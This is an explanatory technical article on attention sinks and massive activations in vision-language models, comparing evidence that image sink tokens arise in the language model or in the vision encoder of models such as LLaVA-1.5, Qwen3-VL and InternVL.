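# Massive activations in attention-sink image tokens of vision-language models

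## How vision-language models read images, and what attention sinks and massive activations are

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text, usually a question about the image, and generates a text reply. Most open models combine a vision encoder, which turns the image into a list of vectors, with a language model, which reads those vectors and the words as one sequence. Inside the language model, a mechanism called attention sets how much each word draws on each part of the image. The word "banana", for example, draws to a large extent on the part that shows the banana. But Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, showed that in LLaVA, an open family of such models, a few image positions receive heavy attention whatever the word is, even though they are unrelated to it. The same positions hold a few numbers hundreds or thousands of times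 larger than those around them. Researchers disagree about where these large numbers come from and whether the model's answers depend on the positions that hold them.

### One image through LLaVA-1.5-7B

LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), has three parts. The vision encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a 24-layer transformer that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 patches (24 rows of 24), each 14 by 14 pixels, and returns a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. The projector, a small two-layer network, maps each of these vectors to 4,096 numbers, the width of the language model's own vectors. The language model is the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna 1.5, which has 32 layers and is a fine-tuned LLaMA-2 (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024). LLaVA therefore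 tends to share LLaMA-2's peculiarities.

Each projected patch vector is an image token. The 576 image tokens come after a short system instruction and before the user's question, and each token in the language model can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The question therefore cannot change the image tokens in any of the 32 layers, so an image token with an abnormal vector has that same vector for every question about the image.

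That vector is the token's hidden state, and each of its 4,096 numbered coordinates is a hidden dimension. Every layer updates the hidden state $h_i$ of token $i$ twice:

$$\hat h_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)), \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = \hat h_i + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\hat h_i))$$

The plus signs are the residual connections. A layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a large number that one layer adds stays there until a later layer subtracts it. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its own entries, which brings every token to the same overall size before the next computation. FFN is the feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. In the LLaMA family it has the form

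$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

where the $W$s are learned matrices, SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads (32 in this model), and each head multiplies the normalised hidden state $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets a weight, and the head then takes a weighted sum of the values:

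$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 128 in this model. The formula for $\alpha_{ij}$ is the softmax. Its denominator makes each query's weights sum to one, so a head cannot assign less attention in total.

Suppose a head's query matches none of 600 tokens. With equal scores, each token gets 1/600 of the weight, and the head adds the average of 600 value vectors, which is mostly noise, to the hidden state. If one token's key instead scores 10 higher than the rest for almost any query, its weight becomes $e^{10}/(e^{10}+599)$, or about 97%. If that token's value vector is also close to zero, the head leaves the hidden state nearly unchanged. A token that does match the query can still get most of the attention if it outscores the ordinary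 tokens by well over 10. Training can therefore favor a token on which heads can place surplus weight with little effect on the hidden state. An attention sink is a token that takes a disproportionate share of attention regardless of content.

### Sinks and massive activations in text-only models

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted language models to process endless text with limited memory, but the obvious method, keeping only the most recent tokens, failed. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.) Replacing the first four tokens with four line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60,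 so their position mattered more than their content. In Llama-2-7B, attention above the bottom two layers went mainly to the first token, so dropping it removed much of the softmax denominator and changed all the other weights. Xiao and colleagues argued that the first token is a natural place for a sink because every later token can attend to it.

Sink tokens also have a few extremely large values in their hidden states. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that in a middle layer of LLaMA-2-7B the median magnitude was about 0.2, while the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. All four were in two hidden dimensions, 1415 and 2533, and on two tokens, the starting token and the first period or line break. They called such values massive activations and loosely defined them as having a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times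 the median of the hidden state. In LLaMA-2-7B, the values appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. They hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

The dimensions are fixed for a given model and differ between models. In LLaMA-2-13B they are 2100 and 4743, and only the starting token has massive activations. In Mixtral-8x7B, words such as "and" and "of" can have them too. Sun and colleagues also added the first delimiter to the known sinks. From layer 3 of LLaMA-2-7B onward, attention concentrated on it as well as on the starting token. The starting token is usually the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker that software puts in front of the text. *House of Cards* (2024) found that putting BOS in front of a test sentence in Llama-2-7B moved the massive activation from the first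 word to BOS, while the first period kept its own. When BOS came after the period, it triggered no massive activation.

RMSNorm shrinks a massive activation before any key is computed, but the token can still attract attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain how in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Using average values from LLaMA-2-7B, a token with 2,557 in one dimension, −1,507 in another and ordinary values elsewhere has a root mean square of about 46. Dividing by that number turns the two extreme entries into roughly 55 and −33, and a typical entry of 0.2 into 0.004. This removes nearly everything particular to the token and leaves almost the same vector in every text, dominated by those two entries. Each head therefore computes almost the same key from it in every text, and training can align many queries with that fixed key.

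Extreme values are only one way to make a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different normalisation. Adding an extra RMSNorm at the output of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of how common sinks are fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. When they replaced RMSNorm with a bounded function, the largest activation was 153 and the sink measure rose to 61.0%. Heavy attention and extreme values usually occur together in today's language models, but measuring one is not enough to establish the other.

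Sun and colleagues argued that attention sinks and massive activations together act as a constant. The sink tokens add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position. Fixing the massive activations at their average values left LLaMA-2-7B's performance unchanged, but setting them to zero severely damaged it. They then trained a small GPT-2 model with an additional learned key and value in each head. It performed as well as the standard model and never developed massive activations. Some recent models have similar mechanisms built in. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found no massive activations on the real tokens of GPT-OSS, which has learned sinks. In Qwen3-Next, which can scale down the output of attention directly, the largest activation they measured was 38.5.

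Qiu and colleagues also described hidden dimensions whose values are large on most tokens, not just on one or two. In LLaMA-2-7B and 13B, these dimensions did not overlap with those of the massive activations, but in Qwen3-235B-A22B they do. In that model, dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also large on most others. A high value in a known sink dimension is therefore weaker evidence that a token is a sink in some models than in others.

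### High-norm patches in vision transformers

Vision encoders also produce outlier tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes isolated bright specks in the attention maps of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The specks were patches whose output vectors had about ten times the usual norm (length). In the model studied most closely, they made up 2.37% of tokens, and their norms diverged from the rest around layer 15 of 40. They lay mostly on uniform background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. Supervised and caption-trained models, including OpenCLIP, had them too.

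Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers recovered a patch's position 41.7% of the time from ordinary tokens, but only 22.8% of the time from high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were more useful for classifying the whole image. The classifiers identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy from high-norm tokens, compared with 17.1% from ordinary ones. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, a standard test of general object recognition, at 69.0% against 65.8%. They concluded that the network recycles redundant patches to store information about the whole image. When they added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input during training, the high-norm patches disappeared.

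Sun and colleagues interpret the same tokens differently. They took DINOv2 models trained with registers and replaced every register, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed; in the large model it fell from 86.3% to 86.2%. If the registers had stored facts about individual images, accuracy should have fallen more, so Sun and colleagues concluded that registers too act as constants. Both findings can be true, since a classifier may extract information from a token that the network itself never uses. But the replacement experiment measured only ImageNet classification, and it tested registers, whereas the classifiers were applied to patches.

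Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in CLIP ViT-L, the model LLaVA uses as its image encoder. They start at layer 13, in fixed dimensions but on patches that vary from image to image. Some of the encoder's 576 vectors may therefore already be abnormal before the language model processes them.

### How researchers understand sinks now

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and sorts the explanations for sinks into four main groups. The first starts from the constraint that attention weights sum to one, and treats the sink as a way for a head to do nothing. The second traces how a few outsized model weights produce massive activations, which in turn produce the attention pattern. The third treats the sink as a constant added to the output, and the fourth as a fixed reference point around which the other tokens' vectors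 arrange themselves. The survey presents these explanations as complementary. That seems right for the first three, which describe why a sink is useful, how the massive activations arise and what the sink adds to the output. The survey describes the evidence for the fourth as mostly correlational. How sinks develop during training is still poorly understood.

Researchers also disagree about whether models lose anything without the outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that either attention sinks or massive activations can be removed without harming language modelling. Qiu and colleagues find that removing normalisation, and the outliers with it, makes training less stable and the final model worse. Both groups tried replacing RMSNorm with the same kind of bounded function. Qiu and colleagues' version diverged at learning rates of 0.001 and above, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues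 used a baseline rate of 0.0003, so the learning rate may explain part of the disagreement.

The survey defines a sink as a token that receives heavy attention and carries little information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) defines it by attention alone, which is safer when researchers disagree about how much information sinks carry. The paper distinguishes two computations that look identical in an attention map. In a "no-op", the sink's value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. In a "broadcast", the value vector has ordinary size, and the head adds one shared vector to many tokens. Both occur in the largest DINOv2 model, no-ops mainly in its early and middle layers and broadcasts in the deeper ones.

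Fesser and colleagues then changed the values of sinks in pretrained vision transformers. Setting a sink's value to zero changed the final patch vectors substantially for broadcast sinks but very little for no-op sinks. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with that of a sink from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with the value of an ordinary token. Most of what these sinks broadcast therefore seems to be the same for every image, which supports the interpretation of the sink as a constant even when it affects the patch vectors.

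None of this necessarily applies to image tokens inside a language model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the text sink largely by its position. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same transformation to it in every text. In the seven models they tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first. Image tokens in LLaVA are neither first in the sequence nor periods. Still, a few of them have extreme values in the same dimensions as BOS, and *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) notes that which tokens have them changes from image to image. Do these extreme values come from the language model or the vision encoder? What happens to the model's answers without those tokens?

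## The case that the extreme values belong to the language model

The same irrelevant patches receive attention from different words. In one LLaVA-1.5-7B example, they receive it from both "knife" and "cup". Kang and colleagues therefore concluded that the cause lay in the image tokens and looked for it in the hidden states.

In one example, the user asks whether the image contains a clock. An image token that was irrelevant to the question but still drew heavy attention had extreme values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, as did the BOS token. An image token relevant to the question did not. Sun and colleagues found LLaMA-2-7B's massive activations in the same two dimensions. A hidden state of 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million possible pairs of dimensions, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

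### The concentration ratio

To find such tokens automatically, Kang and colleagues defined a score, here called the concentration ratio:

$$\phi(x)=\frac{\max_{d\in D_{\text{sink}}}|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}x[d]^2}}$$

Here $x$ is a token's hidden state, $D$ is the number of hidden dimensions and $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of sink dimensions, the few fixed dimensions in which a given language model has its massive activations. The denominator is the root mean square of the token's values. A token whose values all had the same magnitude would score 1, and a token whose only nonzero value was in a sink dimension would score $\sqrt{D}$, which is 64 when $D$ is 4,096. In the clock example, the relevant image token scored 5.8, the irrelevant one 51.6 and BOS 54.7.

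Kang and colleagues then took 100 questions from MME, a benchmark of questions about images, with ten from each category. They plotted each image token's concentration ratio against the attention it received from the text. The highly attended tokens fell into two groups, one with low ratios and one with high. Kang and colleagues set a threshold of 20 to separate the groups and defined every image token at or above it as a sink. Some tokens above 20 receive little attention, but the researchers kept them in the definition because such tokens hardly affect the model.

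The plot separates two groups of tokens but does not show which tokens are relevant to the question. To judge relevance, Kang and colleagues relied on individual attention maps, where removing the tokens above the threshold left mostly the patches that showed the object. They developed the threshold on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and it works less well on other models. Ngnawé and colleagues found that it selects at least 83% of all image tokens in 21 of 25 models.

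### The dimensions follow the language model

Kang and colleagues studied six vision-language models, and for each one they took the sink dimensions of the text-only model it was based on. They plotted hidden states from several of the models, and in each case BOS and the image sink tokens had their extreme values in those dimensions. The table lists the six models and others that Ngnawé and colleagues tested.

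| Text-only base | Sink dimensions | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1415, 2533 | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 2100, 4743 | LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B, VILA-13B |
| Qwen2-7B | 458, 2570 | Qwen2-VL-7B, Molmo-7B-D, LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 458, 2570 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 3584, 3286 | InternVL2-8B |
| Qwen3-8B | 2276 | Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, Molmo2-8B |

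For InternVL2-8B, Kang and colleagues used only dimension 3584, and Ngnawé and colleagues added 3286. Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same pair, which Ngnawé and colleagues take as a sign that the two models' weights share a lineage.

The strongest evidence in the table comes from language models that were each used to build several vision-language models. Three developers each connected their own vision components to Qwen3-8B and used their own training methods, yet the extreme values are in dimension 2276 in all three models. If the vision encoder or the projector determined the dimension, it should differ from model to model.

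The concentration ratio checks only dimensions chosen in advance, so it would miss an image token with an extreme value in another dimension. To cover this possibility, Ngnawé and colleagues used a stricter test, which requires a value at least 1,000 times the median of the layer. They applied it first to the sink dimensions and then to whichever dimension was largest in each token, and the result was the same for each of 300 images in all 25 models. However, they excluded tokens that already had a large value in a sink dimension on entering the language model, so the test covers only values that arise inside the model.

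Four of Kang and colleagues' six models were among the 25, and none of the four passed the stricter test on any image. The image sink tokens in these four models have raised values in the sink dimensions, but the values are too small to meet the original definition of a massive activation.

### When the values appear

The projector could also explain the shared dimensions. Training adjusts the projector until the language model can use its output, so it could have learned to put large numbers into dimensions 1415 and 2533. The image tokens would then resemble BOS before the language model had processed them.

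Kang and colleagues' layer-by-layer results suggest that the extreme values belong to the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the extreme values of image sink tokens first appear at layer 2, as massive activations do in text-only LLaMA-2-7B. They remain at layer 20, and a count of tokens above the threshold shows that sinks persist until the last layer. The image tokens therefore match BOS in both the location of the extreme values and the layer where they begin.

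Kang and colleagues infer from this that image sinks and text sinks have similar causes. Earlier research had traced the attention sink on BOS to the feed-forward networks of the early layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the same networks write the extreme values into some image tokens, and that the residual connections then carry them forward. They did not test this by changing the feed-forward networks. They also report that hiding the sink tokens from the text has little effect on answers, which they see as another similarity with text sinks.

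This is good evidence that the language model produces the extreme values in LLaVA-1.5, but it does not explain why they appear in some image tokens and not in hundreds of others. Kang and colleagues say they do not know how the model selects these tokens or how the selection develops during training.

### Sinks and the background

Their only clue about the selection is location. They used Pascal-VOC and MS-COCO, two datasets that mark object outlines, and counted everything except the main object as background. They then compared the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image sink tokens that were on the background with the share for all image tokens.

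| Dataset | Image sink tokens on background | All image tokens on background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-VOC | 90.5% | 82.9% | 7.6 points |
| MS-COCO | 93.7% | 90.5% | 3.2 points |

Kang and colleagues conclude that sinks tend to be in the background, where there is less to see, much as text sinks tend to be tokens with little meaning. Background tokens are more likely to be sinks, as they expected, but the difference is small. Most sinks are in the background mainly because most of the image is background.

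A rough calculation shows that knowing a token is on the background barely helps to predict whether it becomes a sink. Ngnawé and colleagues found that about 1.3% of image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B pass the threshold of 20, which is seven or eight of the 576. On MS-COCO, about 521 of the 576 tokens would be background, and about seven of those would be sinks. Being on the background therefore raises a token's chance of being a sink from 1.3% to about 1.35%. Some other property must separate the seven sinks from the other 514 background tokens.

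### Ten models compared

If the language model is responsible for sinks, changing it should change the sinks. To test this, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, compared ten models using V\*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large images. V\* provides a box around the object each question is about.

Unlike Kang and colleagues, they defined a sink by the attention it receives. For each image token $j$, they averaged the attention from the question over all $H$ heads and all question tokens $Q$, and then divided by the total for all image tokens $I$:

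$$a_j=\frac{1}{H|Q|}\sum_{h}\sum_{i\in Q}\alpha^{h}_{ij},\qquad r_j=\frac{a_j}{\sum_{j'\in I}a_{j'}}$$

If attention were uniform over $n$ image tokens, each would have a share $r_j$ of $1/n$. A sink is an image token that has at least 100 times that share and lies outside the box. Tokens inside the box are excluded because the object itself can attract this much attention. In the upper half of InternVL3-8B's layers, 85% of the tokens above the 100-fold threshold were inside the box.

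The table shows each model at the layer where its sinks receive the largest share of attention within the image. Zhang and colleagues excluded the first quarter of the layers, where attention rarely concentrates on the object.

| Model | Language model | Sinks per image | Attention relative to uniform | Share of in-image attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 1,259× | 66% |
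| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 1,049× | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 163× | 12% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 342× | 24% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 151× | 8% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 93× | 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 2,093× | 76% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 205× | 63% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 2.7 | 444× | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4 | 2.6 | 488× | 81% |

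Most images have no sink in InternVL3-8B, which is presumably why its average attention is below 100 times uniform. Zhang and colleagues call a model sink-bearing if its sinks hold more than 15% of the in-image attention, and seven of the ten models qualify.

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison is between InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. The two models share a vision encoder, but InternVL3 uses Qwen2.5 as its language model and InternVL3.5 uses Qwen3. Sinks take 2% of in-image attention in InternVL3 and 24% in InternVL3.5. The pattern also holds on HR-Bench, a benchmark of very large images. The shares there are 7% and 41% on 4K images, and 4% and 28% on 8K images. If the encoder alone produced sinks, the two models should have had similar amounts.

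They also found that, in the sink-bearing models outside the Gemma-4 family, the keys of image sinks point in almost the same direction as the key of the text sink, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.95 (1 would mean an identical direction). The text sink exists in the language model before anyone connects a vision encoder, so the direction must come from the language model.

In most of Gemma-4's layers, a token can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, called a sliding window. When a large image comes before the question, the question cannot attend to the text at the start of the prompt, where the text sink is. Gemma-4's image sinks appear only in these sliding-window layers. Zhang and colleagues reduced the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261 so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The text before the image then received 37% to 49% of the question's attention,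 up from almost nothing, and the image's share fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. The weights were the same in both conditions, although the smaller image also showed less detail. These layers seem to use image tokens as a substitute for text they cannot reach.

But Gemma-4 is evidence about attention sinks, not extreme values, because the hidden states of its image sinks have lengths within a factor of two of the median at every layer. The ten-model table also measures only attention, so it supports Kang and colleagues' view of the extreme values only indirectly.

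### How much the language model decides

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the language model largely decides whether a model has image sinks. The InternVL pair alone cannot show this, because the two models are successive releases and each also had its own multimodal training. Zhang and colleagues also ran InternVL3.5 with its own system prompt for extended reasoning, and note that all their measurements depend on the prompt. A cleaner test would be to train two models with the same data and encoder but different language models.

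Another comparison in the same table suggests the opposite. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B are both based on Qwen3-8B but differ in their vision components and training. Sinks take 66% of in-image attention in the first and 24% in the second. That 42-point gap is larger than the 22-point gap between the two InternVL models.

Ngnawé and colleagues found similar variation in the extreme values themselves. They measured the share of 300 MS-COCO photographs that produced a massive activation on at least one image token. Among the models based on Qwen3-8B, the share was 12.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 61.7% for InternVL3.5-8B and 100% for Molmo2-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B is well below InternVL3.5-8B here, the reverse of their order in Zhang and colleagues' table. The two studies measured different things on different images, so neither ranking necessarily reflects a fixed property of the models.

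The language model matters more for whether massive activations occur on image tokens. Five of the language models that Ngnawé and colleagues studied were each the base for two or three vision-language models, twelve in total. For each base, either all of its vision-language models produced massive activations on image tokens or none did. Overall, ten of the 25 vision-language models produced them. If those ten were distributed at random, the chance of all five groups being uniform would be less than 1%. Models with the same base also tend to date from the same period and may have other things in common, so this evidence is not conclusive, but it is stronger than a comparison of a single pair of models.

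Massive activations seem to depend on the particular base language model rather than its family. Qwen2.5-VL-32B produced them on 52% of the photographs, while the 3B, 7B and 72B models in the same series produced none. InternVL3-8B's weak sinks therefore do not show that Qwen2.5 language models in general lack massive activations.

The case for the language model is strong on where the extreme values are and, in LLaVA-1.5, on which part of the network produces them, but much weaker on why a particular image token receives them. That depends at least partly on the vector that the encoder and projector produce for the token. A vector can be ordinary in dimensions 1415 and 2533 but abnormal in others, and CLIP, LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, is known to produce abnormal vectors.

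## The case that some sinks come from the vision encoder

CLIP's abnormal vectors draw attention inside the language model. In *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Luo, Fan and colleagues traced them from the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B into its language model. They concluded that the model has two kinds of image sink. An encoder-born sink already has an abnormally large norm when it leaves the vision encoder. A language-model-born sink has an ordinary norm at that point and becomes a sink inside the language model, as Kang and colleagues described.

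### From high norm to heavy attention

For 300 image-question pairs, Luo and colleagues grouped the image tokens by their norm in the encoder and measured how much attention each group received while the language model wrote its answer. Tokens with higher norms received more attention. Most tokens had norms below 60, but three to five per image had norms above 100 and received about seven times as much attention as the rest.

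The exact cut-off matters little, because few tokens lie near it. When Luo and colleagues sorted the tokens by norm, the norm dropped abruptly, for example from 177.7 to 47.5. They also trained small models with cut-offs from 80 to 120, and scores on the MME benchmark changed by less than 0.2%.

RMSNorm removes differences in norm before attention, so a larger norm alone does not give a token more attention. Some other property of the high-norm tokens must attract it.

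In a second measurement, on 1,000 pairs, Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of sink with the remaining image tokens in four models. Two of the models were versions of TinyLLaVA, a family of small models built like LLaVA. Both use SigLIP, an encoder that Google trained on images and captions.

| Model | Vision encoder | Attention per encoder-born sink | Attention per language-model-born sink | Attention per other image token |
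|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | CLIP | 1.13% | 1.27% | 0.15% |
| TinyLLaVA-0.5B | SigLIP | 0.72% | 1.81% | 0.13% |
| TinyLLaVA-3B | SigLIP | 3.29% | 3.67% | 0.11% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | InternViT | 1.17% | 0.54% | 0.32% |

Sinks that come from the vision encoder receive more attention than ordinary tokens in all four models. In Luo and colleagues' own figures, the ratio ranges from just under four in InternVL2.5-4B to about 30 in TinyLLaVA-3B, although they describe it as three to ten. They also describe the attention to these sinks as comparable to or higher than the attention to sinks that form in the language model, but in TinyLLaVA-0.5B it is less than half as high.

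The percentages seem to be shares of the attention that goes to the image, not of all attention. If an image in LLaVA-7B has four encoder-born sinks, seven language-model-born sinks and 565 other tokens, the figures add up to almost exactly 100%, which would leave nothing for the text. On this reading, each encoder-born sink receives much more attention than an ordinary token, but the four together receive only about 4.5% of the attention within the image, while the ordinary tokens receive about 87%.

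InternVL2.5-4B shows the weakest effect. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the model taking its image vectors from the encoder's last layer, where they think the outliers are weaker. The other three models use the second-last layer. The researchers set the norm cut-off at 35 for InternVL, 100 for LLaVA-7B and 120 for the two TinyLLaVA models.

### Separate hidden dimensions

The two kinds of sink also differ inside the language model. Luo and colleagues averaged the hidden states in the second-to-last language-model layer of LLaVA-7B over 300 examples. The sinks that arise in the language model peaked at dimensions 1415 and 2533, as expected. Those from the vision encoder peaked at 982, 2494 and 3263, regardless of the image or question. The two kinds also peaked in different dimensions in the other three models.

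Kang and colleagues' method checks only dimensions 1415 and 2533. Luo and colleagues suspect that it mixes the effects of the two kinds of sink. But if the two kinds have massive activations in separate dimensions, the method more likely misses the sinks that come from the encoder and counts them as ordinary tokens.

Encoder-born sinks also have much lower peaks. To find sinks inside LLaVA-7B's language model, Luo and colleagues divided each token's values by their root mean square, as in the concentration ratio, and required a result of at least 20 for language-model-born sinks but only 4 for encoder-born ones. A score of 4 is not extreme, since an ordinary image token relevant to the question scored 5.8 in the sink dimensions in Kang and colleagues' clock example.

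Luo and colleagues do not report how large dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263 are on ordinary image tokens. Qiu and colleagues showed that some dimensions are large on most tokens in certain language models, so a comparison with ordinary tokens would be needed to rule this out. The evidence that some sinks come from the vision encoder is therefore stronger for high attention than for extreme values. It counts against the idea that the language model produces every image sink, but it hardly affects the claim that the language model produces the massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533.

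### When the dimensions emerge in training

The encoder produces the abnormal tokens, but Luo and colleagues' training records suggest that it does not determine where those tokens peak in the language model. The researchers trained models in the two stages that LLaVA uses. The first, projector pretraining, adjusts only the projector, and the second, fine-tuning, adjusts the projector and the language model together. The encoder stays frozen throughout, so it returns the same vectors for a given image at every checkpoint.

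For one image, Luo and colleagues tracked the largest values in the hidden states of the encoder-born sinks in a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Stage | Iteration | Largest value (dimension) | Second-largest value (dimension) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector pretraining | 200 | 9.2 (2311) | 8.6 (393) |
| Projector pretraining | 800 | 4.2 (1773) | 3.8 (169) |
| Projector pretraining | 1,400 | 5.2 (599) | 5.2 (1662) |
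| Projector pretraining | 2,000 | 7.7 (1097) | 5.6 (1195) |
| Fine-tuning | 400 | 44.0 (743) | 18.2 (293) |
| Fine-tuning | 1,200 | 34.3 (743) | 17.3 (293) |
| Fine-tuning | 2,400 | 34.2 (743) | 14.1 (293) |
| Fine-tuning | 3,600 | 36.2 (743) | 25.3 (293) |

During projector pretraining, no dimension stood out, and a different dimension had the largest value at each checkpoint. By iteration 400 of fine-tuning, dimension 743 had reached 44.0, more than twice the next largest value, and it remained the largest until fine-tuning ended. In a half-billion-parameter model, dimension 490 reached 70.14 during fine-tuning.

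The encoder therefore produces the abnormal token, but multimodal training determines which dimensions it peaks in. The language model's own sink dimensions, 1415 and 2533, exist before multimodal training. This could be tested by training the same encoder and language model together twice, from different random starting points. Dimensions 1415 and 2533 should remain the language model's sink dimensions in both runs, but the sinks that come from the encoder could peak in different dimensions.

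These checkpoints come from a model with a modified design called DIYSink, not from LLaVA-7B. DIYSink gives sinks from the vision encoder their own projector, and a shared projector might behave differently. It is also not clear which language model was used. Luo and colleagues label it Qwen2-3B, but dimension numbers as high as 2521 would fit Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2,560 dimensions that they also used. Fine-tuning changes both the projector and the language model, so we can't tell from the checkpoints which one creates the peak. Combining the fine-tuned projector with the original language model would help to separate their effects.

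### How the projector spreads the encoder's spike

In *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B on both sides of the projector. Inside CLIP, an encoder-born sink has a massive activation in dimension 650 of the encoder's 1,024, much like those in language models. In the second-last encoder layer, which supplies LLaVA's image vectors, ordinary tokens had values below about 50 in that dimension, while the outliers were above about 70. With a cut-off of 60, they found an average of 2.6 encoder-born sinks per image over 300 images. They also found about seven language-model-born sinks per image, which first appeared at layer 2 of the language model.

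When the encoder-born sinks entered the language model, the single spike was gone. Their values were higher across the dimensions generally, so they had a larger norm than other tokens but no dominant dimension. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the projector, which has no residual connection to carry the spike through and instead computes an entirely new vector. Leaving out small constant terms, its output for an encoder vector $v$ is

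$$P(v)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1 v)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that keeps large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Suppose $v$ consists mostly of one large positive value $s$ in dimension 650. Then $W_1v$ is roughly $s$ times column 650 of $W_1$, written $w_{650}$, and

$$P(v)\approx s\,W_2\,\sigma(w_{650})$$

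with $\sigma$ treated as simply setting negative numbers to zero. The column has an entry for every unit in the projector's middle layer, and $W_2$ then mixes these units together. One large number thus becomes a pattern across all 4,096 dimensions of the language model. The size of the spike sets the length of the new vector, while the projector's weights set its direction.

If this approximation is right, encoder-born sinks from different images should point in almost the same direction when they enter the language model. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) averaged the encoder-born sinks within each of 1,000 images and found that the cosine similarity between different images' averages was above 0.99.

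A shared direction could also explain the attention. RMSNorm removes a token's extra length but keeps its direction, so all encoder-born sinks would have nearly the same key in a given head. Training could then align queries with that key, much as it does with the key of BOS. The extra length may help preserve the direction, because an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. Fan and colleagues make a similar point about all image tokens, whose norms are much larger than those of text tokens. When they shrank all the projected image vectors to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them much more, and the model became worse at understanding images. None of these studies shrank only the encoder-born sinks, so their shared direction is a plausible explanation but not an established one.

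### Do the two accounts conflict?

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the evenly raised values that Choi and colleagues found are compatible with the peaks that Luo and colleagues found at dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263. Choi and colleagues described the tokens as they entered the language model, while Luo and colleagues measured them in its second-last layer, about 30 layers later. A token can enter without a dominant dimension and acquire several on the way. Luo and colleagues' checkpoints are consistent with this, since no dimension dominated before fine-tuning began to change the language model. Tracking the three dimensions through every layer would show where the peaks arise.

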